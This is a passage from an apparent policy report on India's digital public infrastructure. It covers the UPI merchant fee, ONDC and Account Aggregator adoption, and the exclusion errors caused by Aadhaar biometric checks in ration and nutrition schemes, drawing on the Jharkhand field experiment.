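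The fee was due to start on 15 October. Retailers objected, and the case went to the Supreme Court. On 28 September the court refused to suspend the fee but asked the government to explain it (Jain, 2026, *Supreme Court Asks Centre To Explain Decision To Levy Charges*). The government's lawyers told the judges that it would receive none of the money. Two days before the start date, NPCI postponed the fee until after Diwali, in early November. The fee still hadn't begun at the end of November.

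This delay is also holding up the market share cap. NPCI expected the fee to give small apps money to spend on winning customers. A person familiar with the discussions told Business Standard that the decision on the cap would have been easier if the fee were already in place.

### What a fee can cover

A percentage fee covers the cost of a payment only if the payment is large enough. Call the cost of handling one payment c, the fee rate r and the value of the payment v. The fee brings in r × v, so it breaks even when:

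v = c / r

With a cost of two rupees and a fee of 0.3%, the break-even payment v is 2 / 0.003, or about 670 rupees. Goswami used this calculation in August, before the committee had chosen its rate, to argue against a percentage fee. Most UPI payments to merchants are for less than 500 rupees, so the fee would not cover the cost of processing them. Banks and payment firms would then have reason to set minimum amounts or stop serving the smallest shops, as they did with cards, and customers buying tea could easily go back to cash.

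The committee's design avoids most of this problem by exempting payments of 2,000 rupees or less. A 0.4% fee would cover the RBI's estimated cost of two rupees on a payment of 500 rupees. On a payment just above 2,000 rupees, it would bring in about eight rupees, four times that cost. In effect, larger payments would subsidize the exempt ones.

Whether the fridges can pay for all the tea depends on the size of the average payment. Payments above 2,000 rupees make up only about 4% of merchant payments but 67% of their value, according to a Reuters report that Rai cites. If the average merchant payment is a rupees, the fee would raise at most this much per merchant payment, counting the free ones:

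0.004 × 0.67 × a

To raise two rupees per payment, the average payment would have to be about 750 rupees. An average of 600 rupees would raise about 1.60. The fee would actually raise less, because of the 300-rupee maximum, the flat rate for some industries and any exemption for small merchants. But the RBI's cost estimate is four years old, and the cost per payment has probably fallen as volumes have grown. The fee could plausibly cover much of the cost of merchant payments, but payments between people would still need other funding.

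The threshold would also lead some shops to ask customers to split the bill, because a shop would pay nothing on a sale of 2,000 rupees and about eight rupees on a sale of 2,001.

It is much less clear that the fee would help small apps catch up. Under NPCI's plan, the largest part would go to the payers' banks, according to Business Standard. The apps' part would depend on the value of the payments they handle, and PhonePe and Google Pay had about 80% of that value in August 2026, according to VCCircle's *India considers delaying UPI payment fee rollout* (2026). Manur, who supports a fee on large merchants, concedes that firms that already reach many such merchants will benefit first. But investors did expect smaller firms to gain. On news of the delay, Paytm's share price fell 5.5% and that of MobiKwik, a smaller payments company, fell 7%.

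### The argument over charging

Supporters of the fee say it is fair as well as a way to raise money. The free system was meant for people like a street vendor taking a 50-rupee payment. A large company that takes 500,000 rupees by UPI gets its money instantly, handles less cash and spends less on bookkeeping. Rai sees little reason for taxpayers to keep subsidising that company's payments. He also argues that a network this important needs steady spending on security and fraud prevention, which a yearly government grant can't guarantee. NPCI's chief executive, Dilip Asbe, doesn't expect the fee to reduce the number of payments much, according to Hindustan Times' *UPI volumes will largely remain intact despite new MDR rollout* (2026).

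Shopkeepers are more worried about the fee. IANS's *UPI MDR deferral reflects govt's sensitivity to traders' concerns* (2026) reported that several market associations in Delhi welcomed the delay and asked the government to scrap the fee for good. Even if the law stops shops from adding a surcharge, they can still raise their prices a little, so customers may end up paying part of a fee the government has promised they won't pay. Randeep Surjewala, an opposition politician, would rather charge the dominant foreign-owned apps $50–100 million a year, according to Business Today's *UPI MDR* (2026).

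Goswami objects to charging for UPI on economic grounds. An extra payment takes almost nothing from anybody, and each new user makes the network more useful to everyone already on it, so a charge discourages something the country wants more of. People often compare UPI with water, which nobody expects to be free, but a price on water discourages waste, because a litre that one household uses is unavailable to others. Goswami also thinks it matters where in the system the charge falls, because a shop can change its app or bank if either becomes too expensive but can't avoid the single switch.

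He accepts that the fixed costs must be paid, and he prefers Brazil's approach. The central bank there charges the banks and payment firms that use Pix one centavo, a hundredth of a real, for every ten messages, just enough to recover its costs. Those firms can charge merchants for their own services. Manur says competition among them keeps the average merchant fee around 0.22%. On a 3,000-rupee sale, that would be 6.60 rupees, compared with 12 under the Indian plan.

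Brazil's arrangement would be easier to copy for an AI gateway than India's free one. Forwarding a request to a model might cost as little as forwarding a payment message, and a public body could offer that part at cost or for free. But somebody would still have to pay for inference, and the total cost would rise with use.

The Indian plan sets one rate for the whole market, chosen by a committee. In August, Manur warned that lobbying would decide a fee set this way, and that politicians would reopen it before every election. The committee announced its rate in mid-September. By mid-October, retailers had won a delay, and Business Standard's *Festival breather* (2026) reported that the exemption for small merchants might expand to include businesses with annual turnover of up to four million rupees.

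## Open networks without a central switch: ONDC and Account Aggregators

Every UPI payment passes through NPCI's switch, so one committee can set a single price for the whole country. ONDC, the shopping network, and the Account Aggregators, which carry financial records, have no central switch. In this federated design, participants share only a set of rules and a registry of members.

### How an order travels on ONDC

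Suppose Asha wants to buy a bag of rice through one company's shopping app (the buyer app), and her local grocer lists his stock through another company's (the seller app). The two apps communicate through Beckn, an open protocol that lets separate marketplaces, service providers and customers trade with each other, as IBM's *What is ONDC (Open Network for Digital Commerce)?* explains.

1. Asha types "rice", and the buyer app sends her search and location to a search gateway.
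2. The gateway looks in the registry for seller apps that cover groceries in her city and forwards the search to them.
3. The seller apps reply with products and prices. The buyer app decides the order in which Asha sees them.
4. Asha picks a bag, and the gateway drops out. The buyer app asks the grocer's seller app directly for a quote, sends the delivery address and confirms the order.
5. The grocer delivers the rice himself, or his seller app hires a courier on the network with the same sequence of messages, this time as the customer.
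6. The seller app sends updates until the rice arrives. Whichever company collected Asha's money keeps its commission and passes on the rest.

The search gateway handles searches but not orders, so it does much less than the AI gateways some engineers propose. The registry, which matters more, holds each participant's network address and public key, a code that lets others check the participant's digital signature. The grocer's seller app can therefore verify an order from a buyer app it has never dealt with.

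The company behind ONDC runs the registry. If it removes a participant, the others will reject that participant's messages. So a federated design still has a point of control, but its operator sees much less than the operator of a central switch would. The government told the Rajya Sabha (2023), the upper house of parliament, that ONDC has no central system that monitors all transactions. In an AI layer built this way, the contract-summary firm in Pune could find a model company in the registry and send it the contract directly, and no gateway operator could read it.

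### Discounts, groceries and metro tickets

The first ONDC order was a bunch of coriander, delivered in Bengaluru on 29 April 2022. The network passed a million transactions in May 2023, 100 million in August 2024 and 500 million on 25 July 2026, according to ONDC's *Our journey*. ONDC's *Building Bharat’s Digital Commerce Infrastructure* reports 218 million transactions in the year to March 2026, or about 18 million a month. UPI handles roughly that many in half an hour.

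These totals include taxi rides, metro tickets and delivery jobs, so a meal delivered by a courier hired through the network may count twice. Retail orders are a better measure of how ONDC has done as an alternative to Amazon.

| Month | Retail orders |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | 1,281 |
| September 2023 | 608,307 |
| December 2023 | 2.1 million |
| March 2024 | 3.6 million |
| June 2024 | 6.01 million |
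| October 2024 | 6.5 million |
| February 2025 | 4.6 million |

The January and September 2023 figures come from Outlook Business' *ONDC Hits Record 53,000 Retail Orders In A Day*, and the December 2023 and June 2024 figures come from IndBiz's *ONDC sees 12% rise in transactions in June, driven by retail surge* (2024). The March figure comes from Moneycontrol's *ONDC monthly retail purchases surge sixfold in six months*, and the last two come from LocalCircles, an Indian consumer survey company.

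Much of the growth came while ONDC was paying for discounts. It raised its incentives to participating apps in October 2023, and retail orders more than tripled by December. Moneycontrol attributed the growth that followed to discounts, seller incentives, the arrival of brands such as Domino's and McDonald's, and expansion to more cities. In September 2024, ONDC lowered the limit on incentives by 84%, from 25 million rupees to 4 million, according to Inc42's *Riding On Festive Season, ONDC Logs 14 Mn Transactions In October* (2024). Five months later, retail orders were 29% below their peak.

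That comparison is a bit unfair to ONDC, because the peak came during the festive shopping season. Orders were down 23% from June 2024, an ordinary month, and the 4.6 million total was still more than seven times that of September 2023. The discounts seem to have attracted many temporary customers as well as some who stayed.

PhonePe's grocery app, Pincode, left ONDC in 2024, and LocalCircles reported that sellers were leaving too. But Uber's courier service joined in late 2025, and Walmart's Flipkart planned to launch food delivery through ONDC in August or September 2026, according to Anshu (2026), in *Flipkart Food Delivery*. Small firms have found business in delivery, where ONDC credits regional and local operators with 35% of fulfilled orders.

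Transport grew while retail shrank. ThePrint reported that monthly transport orders, which include taxi rides and metro tickets, rose from 3.6 million in April 2024 to 9.4 million a year later, when they made up 58% of the network's total. By September 2026, people were making more than 500,000 metro and bus journeys a day with ONDC tickets, about 30% of India's online public transport transactions, according to Orissa Diary's *Delhi CM highlights ONDC-enabled metro, bus ticketing* (2026). At that rate, metro and bus tickets alone come to about 15 million a month.

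Metro tickets have done much better than rice on ONDC, and openness can't explain the difference because both are sold over the same open network. A ticket needs no stock, packing or courier, and the passenger knows it works when the gate opens. Supply is also much easier to assemble, because one agreement with Delhi Metro brings in every metro journey in the city, while one agreement with a grocer brings in one shop. Metro operators are mostly public bodies, so governments could bring them in without having to persuade thousands of private owners.

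ONDC is trying to make local shops easier to buy from. Under NearU, a pilot due to start in Delhi in December 2026, a customer orders a phone from a common catalogue, and the network broadcasts the order to shops within four or five kilometres. Any shop that has the phone can take the order, and the target is delivery within four hours, according to Business Standard's *ONDC takes on quick commerce with NearU* (2026). Commercial rivals with their own small warehouses typically deliver in 10 to 20 minutes.

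### How a bank statement travels

Suppose Ravi applies for a loan and the lender wants to see six months of statements from his Canara Bank account. Borrowers usually had to upload PDFs, which they could alter, or hand over their online banking passwords. The Account Aggregator network replaces both methods.

The lender first sends an aggregator a consent request that specifies which records it wants, for what period and purpose, how often it may collect them and how long it may keep them. Ravi chooses his Canara account and approves the request with the aggregator, which creates a signed record of his consent. The lender then asks for the data and supplies an encryption key. Canara checks the consent, encrypts the statements so that only the lender can open them, and sends them to the lender through the aggregator.

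The aggregator can't read the statements and isn't allowed to store them, as Business Standard's *Interoperability within AA network may reduce drop-offs at lender's end* (2026) explains. But because it handles the consent, it knows that Ravi approached this lender, which bank he uses and when he applied. This reveals far less than his spending history would, though a rival lender might still pay for it.

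Ravi can withdraw his consent through the aggregator, which then stops any further collection. The lender still has the statements it already collected. The consent record says when the lender must delete them, but the aggregator can't check whether the lender does. If a loan needs only one set of statements, withdrawing consent the next day changes very little.

This kind of consent has hardly spread beyond finance, and Policy Circle points out that India has not extended it to health, agriculture or commerce.

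### From one million consents to 620 million

The network opened to the public in September 2021. By August 2022, customers had linked 0.97 million accounts and given 0.93 million consents (Panda, *All 12 public sector banks go live on account aggregator network*). Linked accounts reached 284.6 million by March 2026, according to the finance ministry's Department of Financial Services, and had passed 310 million by September, according to Sahamati (2026), the network's self-regulatory body. Total consents reached 620 million by late 2026 (Business Standard, *Account aggregator network moves to common economic model from Dec 1*, 2026).

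Sahamati estimates that lenders used the network for 36.8 million loans worth 3.82 trillion rupees in the year to March 2026. These loans made up 8.4% of lending to individuals and small businesses by value and 11.8% by number, according to IANS's *India's Account Aggregator ecosystem drives Rs 3.82 lakh crore loans in FY26* (2026). Many of these borrowers could presumably have got a loan by submitting their financial records as PDFs, so the figures measure use of the network and not extra lending.

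CGAP is a research group outside the industry that works on financial services for poor people. Its *Convenience Drives Rapid Adoption of Account Aggregators in India* reports that 21% of recent loan applicants surveyed in 2024 remembered using an aggregator, up from 10% in 2023. Borrowers who shared their bank data mostly hoped for a larger loan or a lower interest rate.

The Account Aggregator network grew for five years without the interoperability that UPI had from the start. Ravi could share his statements only if his lender and his bank both worked with the same aggregator, and he often had to register with a new one. Each connection took technical and legal work, so financial institutions usually stopped at four or five aggregators, according to Venkatesh Krishnamoorti, who runs the aggregator Saafe.

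The arithmetic is as unfriendly as it was for banks without a switch. In October 2026 the network had 16 aggregators, 177 institutions that supply data and 1,212 that use it. To connect every institution to every aggregator would take:

16 × (177 + 1,212) = 22,224 links

If each institution instead connected to one aggregator, and the aggregators all connected to each other, the network would need 1,389 links between institutions and aggregators and 120 among the aggregators. The Reserve Bank ordered a change in this direction in October 2026 and later moved the deadline forward to 1 December. Some large banks were likely to need longer, according to Business Standard's *Cutoff for interoperability in account aggregator network now December 1* (2026).

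The missing connections helped to concentrate the market, so the network depends heavily on a few companies even though it has no central switch. Krishnamoorti says most of the business has stayed with the top five aggregators. Even if those five split the whole market equally, the HHI would be 2,000, above the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. One technology supplier, MoneyOne, advertises that it powers half of all aggregator traffic, though that figure may include traffic for which it supplies only the bank's software.

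Banks also had little reason to make the service reliable, since they paid for the systems that send the data and earned nothing from them. A common price list, in force since 1 December, gives them a share of a fee that lenders pay. A bank gets its share only if enough of its data transfers succeed each month, with the threshold starting at 80%, according to Business Standard's *Account aggregator network gets a rate card; tech middlemen cut out* (2026). Customers like Ravi pay no direct charge.

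### Is openness enough?

| | UPI | ONDC | Account Aggregators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route of messages | Through NPCI's switch | Directly between apps, after a search through a gateway | Through one of 16 aggregators |
| Pressure to take part | Banks that offer an app must open their customers' accounts to the network | Little on private sellers | Strong on state-owned banks |
| Gain for the user | Free, instant payment | Lower prices, if sellers or apps offer them | Less paperwork and perhaps a better loan |
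| Proof of delivery | Banks confirm within seconds | Immediate for a metro ticket, hard for goods | The lender receives the bank's own file |
| Complaints | The app or bank, with the switch's record as evidence | The buyer app, which has to involve the seller app and courier | The aggregator, bank or lender, all under financial regulators |

No law made the banks join the aggregator network, but all 12 state-owned banks had joined by August 2022, after what Panda calls a "nudge" from the finance minister. They brought in more than a billion accounts. In October 2023 the RBI amended its rules to require any institution it regulates that collects data through the network to supply its own customers' data in return. UPI has a similar rule for banks. ONDC has no comparable rule for retailers, so a big online shop can stay out and not share access to its customers.

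ONDC's lower fees mostly benefit the seller. It offered near-zero platform fees, compared with 25–40% on Amazon and Flipkart, according to Business Standard (2025). On a 400-rupee bag of rice, a 25% fee is 100 rupees. The grocer could pass some of that saving on to Asha, but he still has to cover delivery and the buyer app's commission. If he keeps the rest, she has no reason to leave the app she already uses.

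Complaints are even harder to handle. If the rice arrives wet, Asha complains to her buyer app, which never handled the rice. The buyer app passes the complaint to the seller app, which may blame the courier. Amazon can refund her at once and work out later who should bear the loss. On an open network, three companies have to agree on what happened. A central switch wouldn't help much, because its record of their messages wouldn't show what condition the rice was in.

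Defenders of ONDC say critics expect too much too soon. A former executive told ThePrint that incentives were meant only to stimulate demand at first, and that each kind of trade grows at its own pace. Calviño (2026), in *ONDC passes 500 million transactions as India’s open commerce network scales*, adds that a payment mostly moves money and information, while a shop also has to manage stock, delivery, returns and disputes. ONDC's chief executive, Vibhor Jain, rejects the comparison with marketplaces and calls the network "open rails" that don't compete for market share.

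Youth is a weak explanation for ONDC's limited adoption, because UPI was handling a billion payments a month three and a half years after its pilot, and ONDC has had more than four years. It is a stronger explanation for the aggregators, which will soon learn how many customers they were losing to missing connections. The argument that these networks face harder markets is convincing, but it implies that openness alone doesn't produce adoption. If people won't switch to a new way of buying groceries without reliable couriers, quick refunds and lower prices, somebody has to supply those as well as a common protocol.

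## Who is shut out when access depends on an identity check

Around 800 million Indians get subsidised grain from government ration shops. To collect it, someone in the family normally has to pass a fingerprint check against the Aadhaar database, and a family that fails may eat less that month. Unlike ONDC, which nobody has to use to buy rice, the ration shops show what can happen when people depend on a shared identity system for something essential.

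The government introduced the check because so much grain was going missing. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) reports an estimate that 42% went missing nationwide in 2011–12. Economists call this leakage, the part of a benefit that the government pays for but the intended people never receive. The shopkeepers, known as dealers, could sell the grain on the open market for at least five times the subsidised price. Some dealers drew rations for "ghosts", people who had died or never existed and so could not pass a fingerprint check. But the check can also turn away someone who is entitled to the grain, which is called an exclusion error.

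### A fingerprint at the ration shop

The example here is Sunita, a farm labourer in the eastern state of Jharkhand. The steps below follow Muralidharan and colleagues and Mudliar's *Authenticating Welfare Efficiency* (2026), which draws on a decade of fieldwork in rural India.

1. Before the first visit, someone has to link the Aadhaar number of at least one family member to the family's ration card. A misspelt name or a wrong birth date can block this, and officials sometimes link a number to the wrong card. India Development Review's *Infrastructures of exclusion* describes a farmer whom a dealer turned away because of such a mistake.
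2. At the shop, the dealer connects a handheld machine to the internet and types in the card number. If there is no signal or the server is down, Sunita has to wait or come back another day, and may lose a day's wages.
3. The machine lists the family members with linked numbers, and the dealer selects Sunita. If her name isn't there, she can't go any further.
4. Sunita puts a finger on the scanner. The machine sends the print to the central Aadhaar database, which compares it with her stored print and returns a yes or a no. Farm work, injuries and age wear fingerprints down, so the right person can get a no.
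5. After three failures, Sunita can ask for a one-time password by text message. She needs a working phone with the number that Aadhaar has on record, and it can't be with her husband on a building site in another state.
6. After a yes, the dealer weighs out the grain and records the amount. The check doesn't stop him from recording 20 kilograms and handing over 18.

A chain of steps can be unreliable even when each step is fairly reliable. In a 2017 Hyderabad survey cited by India Development Review, 66% of households reported glitches in at least one of the system's five technical components. If the glitches were unrelated, and one in five households had trouble with each component, the total would be about the same, since 1 − 0.8⁵ is about 0.67.

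Three attempts at the scanner may sound generous. Suppose that 5% of all scans fail. If every failure were bad luck, such as a badly placed finger, the share of people who failed three times in a row would be:

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or one in 8,000

But a worn fingerprint is just as worn on the second try. Say that one person in 20 has prints that fail nine times out of ten, while everyone else's fail one time in 200. About 5% of scans still fail, but the share of people who fail three in a row is now:

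0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.036, or one in 27

The average shop in the Jharkhand study served 257 households. If each sent one person a month, random failures of the identity check alone would turn away one family every two and a half years. Failures caused by worn fingerprints would turn away nine families every month, mostly the same ones.

When a fingerprint check fails, sending someone else is more likely to work than having the same person try again, because the second person has different fingerprints. Many families send a child. Mudliar obtained official data for rural Rajasthan and found that children from households below the poverty line were overrepresented in the ration checks compared with children from better-off households. Some of these children miss several days of school a month to complete the checks.

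Old people who live alone have no such option and are also less likely to have a phone for the password. The Wire's *Digital Exclusion* describes Sukra Oram, 82, whose hands had changed so much with age that she could no longer pass the check, and who died without getting her benefits back.

### The Jharkhand experiment

We can't tell from stories like this how many people a check shuts out, because some families went without rations before it existed. The best evidence comes from Jharkhand, where the state government let Muralidharan and colleagues choose at random which areas would get the fingerprint machines first. Of 132 sub-districts, 87 got them from August 2016 and 45 the following spring. Together, the sub-districts were representative of a population of 15.1 million beneficiaries. The researchers surveyed about 3,800 households and compared what families said they had received with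 the government's records of what it had sent.

In the areas of Jharkhand still waiting for fingerprint machines, about 20% of the value of the rations never reached families. At most 3% of the households on the ration list were fake. Most of the loss came from months in which real families received nothing, though nearly all of them wanted their rations. Fingerprint checks are best at preventing people from collecting rations in the names of fake households, and that kind of fraud was already rare.

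On its own, the check saved the government no money. Leakage didn't fall, and the average family received about as much as before. The cost of collecting rations, in travel and time, rose 17%, from 41 to 48 rupees a month, partly because the number of wasted trips doubled.

A smaller group did much worse than the average. The share of beneficiaries who got nothing in a given month was 2.4 percentage points higher in areas with machines, which implies that almost 300,000 people lost their rations. That estimate alone is a little weak, because it is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The evidence is much stronger for the 23% of households whose cards had no linked Aadhaar number when the study began. Their chance of getting nothing rose by 10 points. Since 23% of 10 points is 2.3 points, this group accounts for nearly all of the overall increase.

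The households that lost out tended to be poorer and less educated than the rest. They lost out even though a big effort had linked 94.5% of the cards in those areas by October 2016. Areas with a weak phone signal did no worse than others, although many people had expected them to. The most harmful failure in Jharkhand seems to have been in the first step, linking the card, which happens in a government office before any fingerprint is scanned. Unreadable fingerprints and broken connections probably explain more of the wasted trips.

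### When the state cut deliveries

The machines also gave the state digital records of what each shop had handed out. In July 2017, Jharkhand began using these records to decide how much rice and wheat to send, a step called reconciliation. Until then, a shop whose customers were entitled to 1,000 kilograms a month received 1,000 kilograms, whatever it had done with the last delivery. After that, the state subtracted the grain the shop should still have had in stock.

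A dealer might hand out 850 kilograms a month and secretly sell the other 150. After eight months of digital records, the state believes he has 1,200 kilograms in stock, so it sends him nothing in July and expects him to serve everyone from that. If he has already sold it, his customers get nothing.

Reconciliation began everywhere at the same time, so this part of the study was not an experiment. Muralidharan and colleagues compared July with the trend over the previous six months. They also looked at salt, sugar and kerosene, which the state went on delivering as before. Deliveries of rice and wheat fell sharply in July, and so did the amounts families received. There was no such drop for the other goods.

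| Areas | Period in 2017 | Fall in value sent, per card per month | Part that was lower leakage | Part that was lost rations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines for 11 months | July | 182 rupees | 66% | 34% |
| Machines for 11 months | July–October average | 86 rupees | 51% | 49% |
| Machines for 2 months | July | 92 rupees | 78% | 22% |
| Machines for 2 months | July–October average | 46 rupees | 66% | 34% |

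In the areas that had used identity-check machines longest, nearly half of the government's savings over four months came from food that families should have received but did not. Judged by the spending figures alone, all of the savings would have looked like a success.

Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that an extra 1.2 to 1.7 million people got nothing in July. Including those shut out by the identity check itself, they estimate that 1.5 to 2 million people lost their benefits at some point, or 10–13% of the beneficiaries the study represents. The journal version, *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025), gives the same total.

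The records were also less trustworthy than they looked. Families told interviewers that they had received less grain than they had signed for with their fingerprints. They had some reason to go along with this, since a shop that recorded handing out less grain one month would receive less to hand out the next.

### Pain without gain?

The economists Drèze and Khera helped run a survey of 890 randomly selected households in 32 Jharkhand villages in June 2017, and concluded that the fingerprint check caused "pain without gain". In a rejoinder published in September 2020, they and the economist Somanchi welcomed the experiment as confirmation but objected to the claim that the reforms had reduced leakage.

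The researchers think the state had mostly recovered grain that dealers had diverted earlier, which it could do only once. By the fourth month, leakage was above its previous trend and families were still getting less. The policy angered dealers and cardholders so much that the state dropped it within four months and didn't bring it back until August 2018.

Drèze and colleagues also explain how reconciliation can hurt someone who had been coping. Their example is Olasi, a widow who lives alone and can't pass the identity check, perhaps because her fingerprints are rough. Her dealer used to give her rice anyway, because the state sent him a full delivery every month. Under reconciliation, he supplies any rice without a matching record at his own expense.

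In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar agreed that the check had done no good by itself. They also accepted that their articles for the public should have said that only the first part was an experiment. But they stood by the finding on leakage, because nobody had offered another explanation for such a sudden drop in rice and wheat alone. A shop licence is worth less if its holder can no longer sell the grain on the side, and even before reconciliation began, dealers in the areas with machines expected the going bribe for one to be 72% lower.

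The researchers blamed most of the harm on how Jharkhand managed the change. The state gave people no practical way around a failed check and held dealers responsible for up to 11 months of missing stock. To estimate the effect of forgiving that stock, the researchers used the random order in which areas had received machines. Shops in the early areas had an average of 7,715 kilograms of undistributed grain on their records, compared with 3,346 in the later ones. Projecting from this difference to a shop with none, they estimated that reconciliation would have reduced the value sent by 59 rupees per card, while families would have received about 7 rupees more, an increase too small to distinguish from zero. Leakage would have fallen by about 66 of 86 rupees, or 77%.

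Drèze and colleagues call this very speculative. That seems a little harsh, since some shops had almost no missing stock, though only 15% were missing less than a tenth of a month's supply. An average can also hide people like Olasi. Forgiving her dealer's old stock would not help her pass the fingerprint check, and he would still lose money by giving her rice.

In their last reply, *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Drèze, Khera and Somanchi (2020) said their main concern was whether anyone had shown a sustained fall in leakage, and nobody had. The study covers four months of a policy that the state enforced less and less, so it can't show what a well-run version would do over several years. The claim that a better transition would have avoided most of the harm is plausible, but it is a forecast. Both sides agree that a compulsory check without a working alternative denied food to people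 who were entitled to it.

### Cancelled cards

A family that fails an identity check loses one month's grain and can try again, but a cancelled ration card is much harder to put right. In March 2017, Jharkhand's most senior civil servant announced that ration cards without a linked Aadhaar number would become void on 5 April. The government later listed the cancellation of "fake" cards among its achievements.

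Jharkhand deleted about 6% of the ration cards in the ten study districts between October 2016 and May 2018, including 36% of the cards that weren't linked to Aadhaar and 2% of those that were. The Wire (2020) reports that the state had cancelled 213 of the 3,901 cards in the researchers' sample. Only 26 of the cancelled cards were fake, and the other 187, or 88%, belonged to real households.

The 187 households were real, but some may not have been eligible for their cards. Drèze and colleagues think these were a small minority, because most households in rural Jharkhand qualify. Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old whose family had lost its card, died in September 2017 after going hungry. The government blamed malaria, but the state's food minister confirmed that officials had cancelled the card because it wasn't linked to Aadhaar.

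Ration card cancellations have since become routine across India. States deleted 24.9 million cards between 2020 and late 2025, according to yearly figures in *States/UTs delete 2.49 cr ration cards since 2020* (The Siasat Daily, 2025). In December 2025, the responsible minister called more than 20 million cards "ineligible and bogus" (*Over Two Crore Bogus Ration Cards Removed*, News On AIR, 2025). His ministry says no state has reported cancelling a card solely because someone failed to complete an identity check, and that it has received no specific complaints of wrongful cancellation (*Over 2.49 crore ration cards cancelled nationwide in five years*, The Crossbill).

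Jharkhand's 88% should not be applied to the whole country, because many of these cards belonged to people who had died or moved. But Jharkhand's government also called its cancelled cards fake, and it took door-to-door interviews to show otherwise.

The central government now sends the states lists of suspicious cases to investigate. It had flagged 59.6 million by 2026, and the states had removed 23.5 million people, according to Kashmir Life's *Over 43,000 Ineligible Ration Card Beneficiaries Removed in Jammu Kashmir, Parliament Informed*. The Free Press Journal's *States Eliminate 2.12 Crore Fake PDS Beneficiaries After Centre’s Data Audit* lists warning signs such as duplicate entries, an age above 100 and "silent" cards that nobody has used for some time. The first two are worth investigating, but an unused card is weaker evidence of fraud, because a widow who has given up after months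 of failed scans leaves the same empty record as a beneficiary who doesn't exist.

### Checking everyone again

In March 2025, the central government told the states to verify everyone listed on a ration card by the end of April, and warned that it might withhold subsidies and cut grain allocations if they didn't. About 76% of cardholders had completed verification by the deadline, but the share ranged from 98% in Karnataka to under 7% in Delhi. Odisha suspended rice for more than two million eligible people who hadn't completed it, according to India Development Review.

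This drive is much more demanding than the monthly check. To collect rice, a family needs one member whose fingerprint scans. To complete verification, all of them have to pass, by fingerprint or iris. If one person in 20 has trouble with the check, the chance that a family of five includes at least one of them is:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

Migrant workers can be turned away even though the rules let them verify their identity at any ration shop in the country. Researchers from LibTech, an Indian group that studies public services, met workers whom dealers had sent away. A security guard in Bangalore travelled back to his village in Odisha because he was afraid of losing his place on the ration card, and he worried that he would lose his job because of the trip. The government also offers a face recognition app, but it requires a smartphone and a phone number linked to Aadhaar.

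Face recognition has gone furthest in another scheme, which gives take-home food to pregnant women, nursing mothers and small children through village centres called anganwadis. It became compulsory there in July 2025. A worker photographs the woman with a phone, and an app compares the picture with her Aadhaar photo.

Rizwan (2026) interviewed more than 15 of these workers and several of the women for *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India*. Renu, a 26-year-old in Jharkhand, stopped receiving food ten weeks after giving birth because her face no longer matched a photo taken when she was 18. She couldn't use a one-time password either, because her husband had the phone in Delhi. The government has not disclosed whether anyone tested the system's accuracy on pregnant women before it became compulsory.

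The ministry reported that 52.7% of eligible people had received food through face recognition by the end of 2025, though its own counts, 27.9 million out of 47.3 million, give 59%. Some workers fed people without a scan, and some centres in Jharkhand had received no food to give out for two months, so Rizwan's statement that nearly half had been "locked out" is stronger than the figures support.

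The official figures for June 2026 look far better. The ministry reported matching 97.87% of 43.7 million people, which left 932,322 unmatched, according to South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026). The rate was 99.94% in Karnataka but only 75% in Arunachal Pradesh, a mountainous state in the north-east. When members of parliament asked how many people had received their food late or not at all, the ministry didn't give a number.

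Part of the improvement may come from deletions. Workers told Rizwan that their supervisors wanted centres to show 100% and had instructed them to replace women who kept failing with others who could pass. A centre with 40 women on its list and 36 matches scores 90%. If the worker deletes the other four, the centre scores 100% without feeding anyone new. The official number of eligible people fell by 3.6 million between December and June, almost four times the number the ministry reports as unmatched. Some children will have grown too old for the scheme, and the ministry may have changed how it counts.

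The Press Information Bureau says these checks prevent leakage and eliminate ghost entries. That may be true, but the ministry has not published an estimate of how much fraud they have stopped. Without one, it is impossible to tell whether the scheme has repeated Jharkhand's mistake of imposing a strict check where ghost entries were rare.

### What a fallback has to do

The food ministry lists several alternatives to a fingerprint at ration shops: iris scans, one-time passwords, authentication by another family member, a nominated person in exceptional cases, and machines that work offline. It has also advised states not to refuse grain to genuine beneficiaries because of technical problems, according to Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir Sees 1.5 Lakh Ration Cards Deleted Over Five Years*. But a parliamentary committee found in July 2026 that checks still regularly fail for old people and manual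 labourers, and it asked for other ways to authenticate them, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary* (2026).

A fallback has to work for the people who fail the main check. A password sent by text message often doesn't, because few ration-card holders have a reliable phone number correctly linked to Aadhaar, according to *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India’s Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2022). Simpler methods that don't need a phone, a signal or a clear fingerprint did better in Andhra Pradesh, where staff could take a fingerprint on paper or have a trusted local official vouch for someone.

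The person at the counter also needs the authority to use the fallback immediately, without losing money by doing so. Advice from Delhi won't help Olasi much if her dealer has to pay for her rice himself. A manual override should therefore count as a proper transaction in the records that determine his next delivery.

Dealers could abuse this by inventing failed scans, so someone would have to watch for shops with suspiciously many overrides. Muralidharan and colleagues recommend measuring what beneficiaries experience as the reforms happen, and in their Jharkhand paper they suggest regularly phoning a random sample to ask whether they got their food. Those calls would catch invented failures and also find people who had been turned away after a failed scan. Some fraud would still get through, but there wasn't much identity fraud to begin with. If overrides had let every ghost beneficiary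 in Jharkhand keep drawing rations, about 3% of the grain would have been lost.

Some services need much less checking. If ghost beneficiaries are the main problem, the state can verify its list every few years instead of checking people's identity at every visit. The 2022 review also points out that strict checks make most sense for goods like rice, where one person's use leaves less for others. Letting an ineligible person into an adult education class or a farming clinic does little harm. A public AI advice line for farmers would be more like the clinic, though each answer would cost some money to generate. A daily limit on questions from each phone number would protect most of the line's budget without requiring anyone to prove who they are.

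## What courts have ruled on compulsory identity and data collection

In August 2017, while Jharkhand was withholding grain from ration shops, India's Supreme Court ruled that Indians have a fundamental right to privacy. The case began in 2012, when K. S. Puttaswamy, a retired High Court judge, challenged Aadhaar, which then had no statute behind it. The government argued that the constitution didn't guarantee privacy, citing two old rulings by benches of eight and six judges. Only a larger bench could overrule them, so nine judges took up the question.

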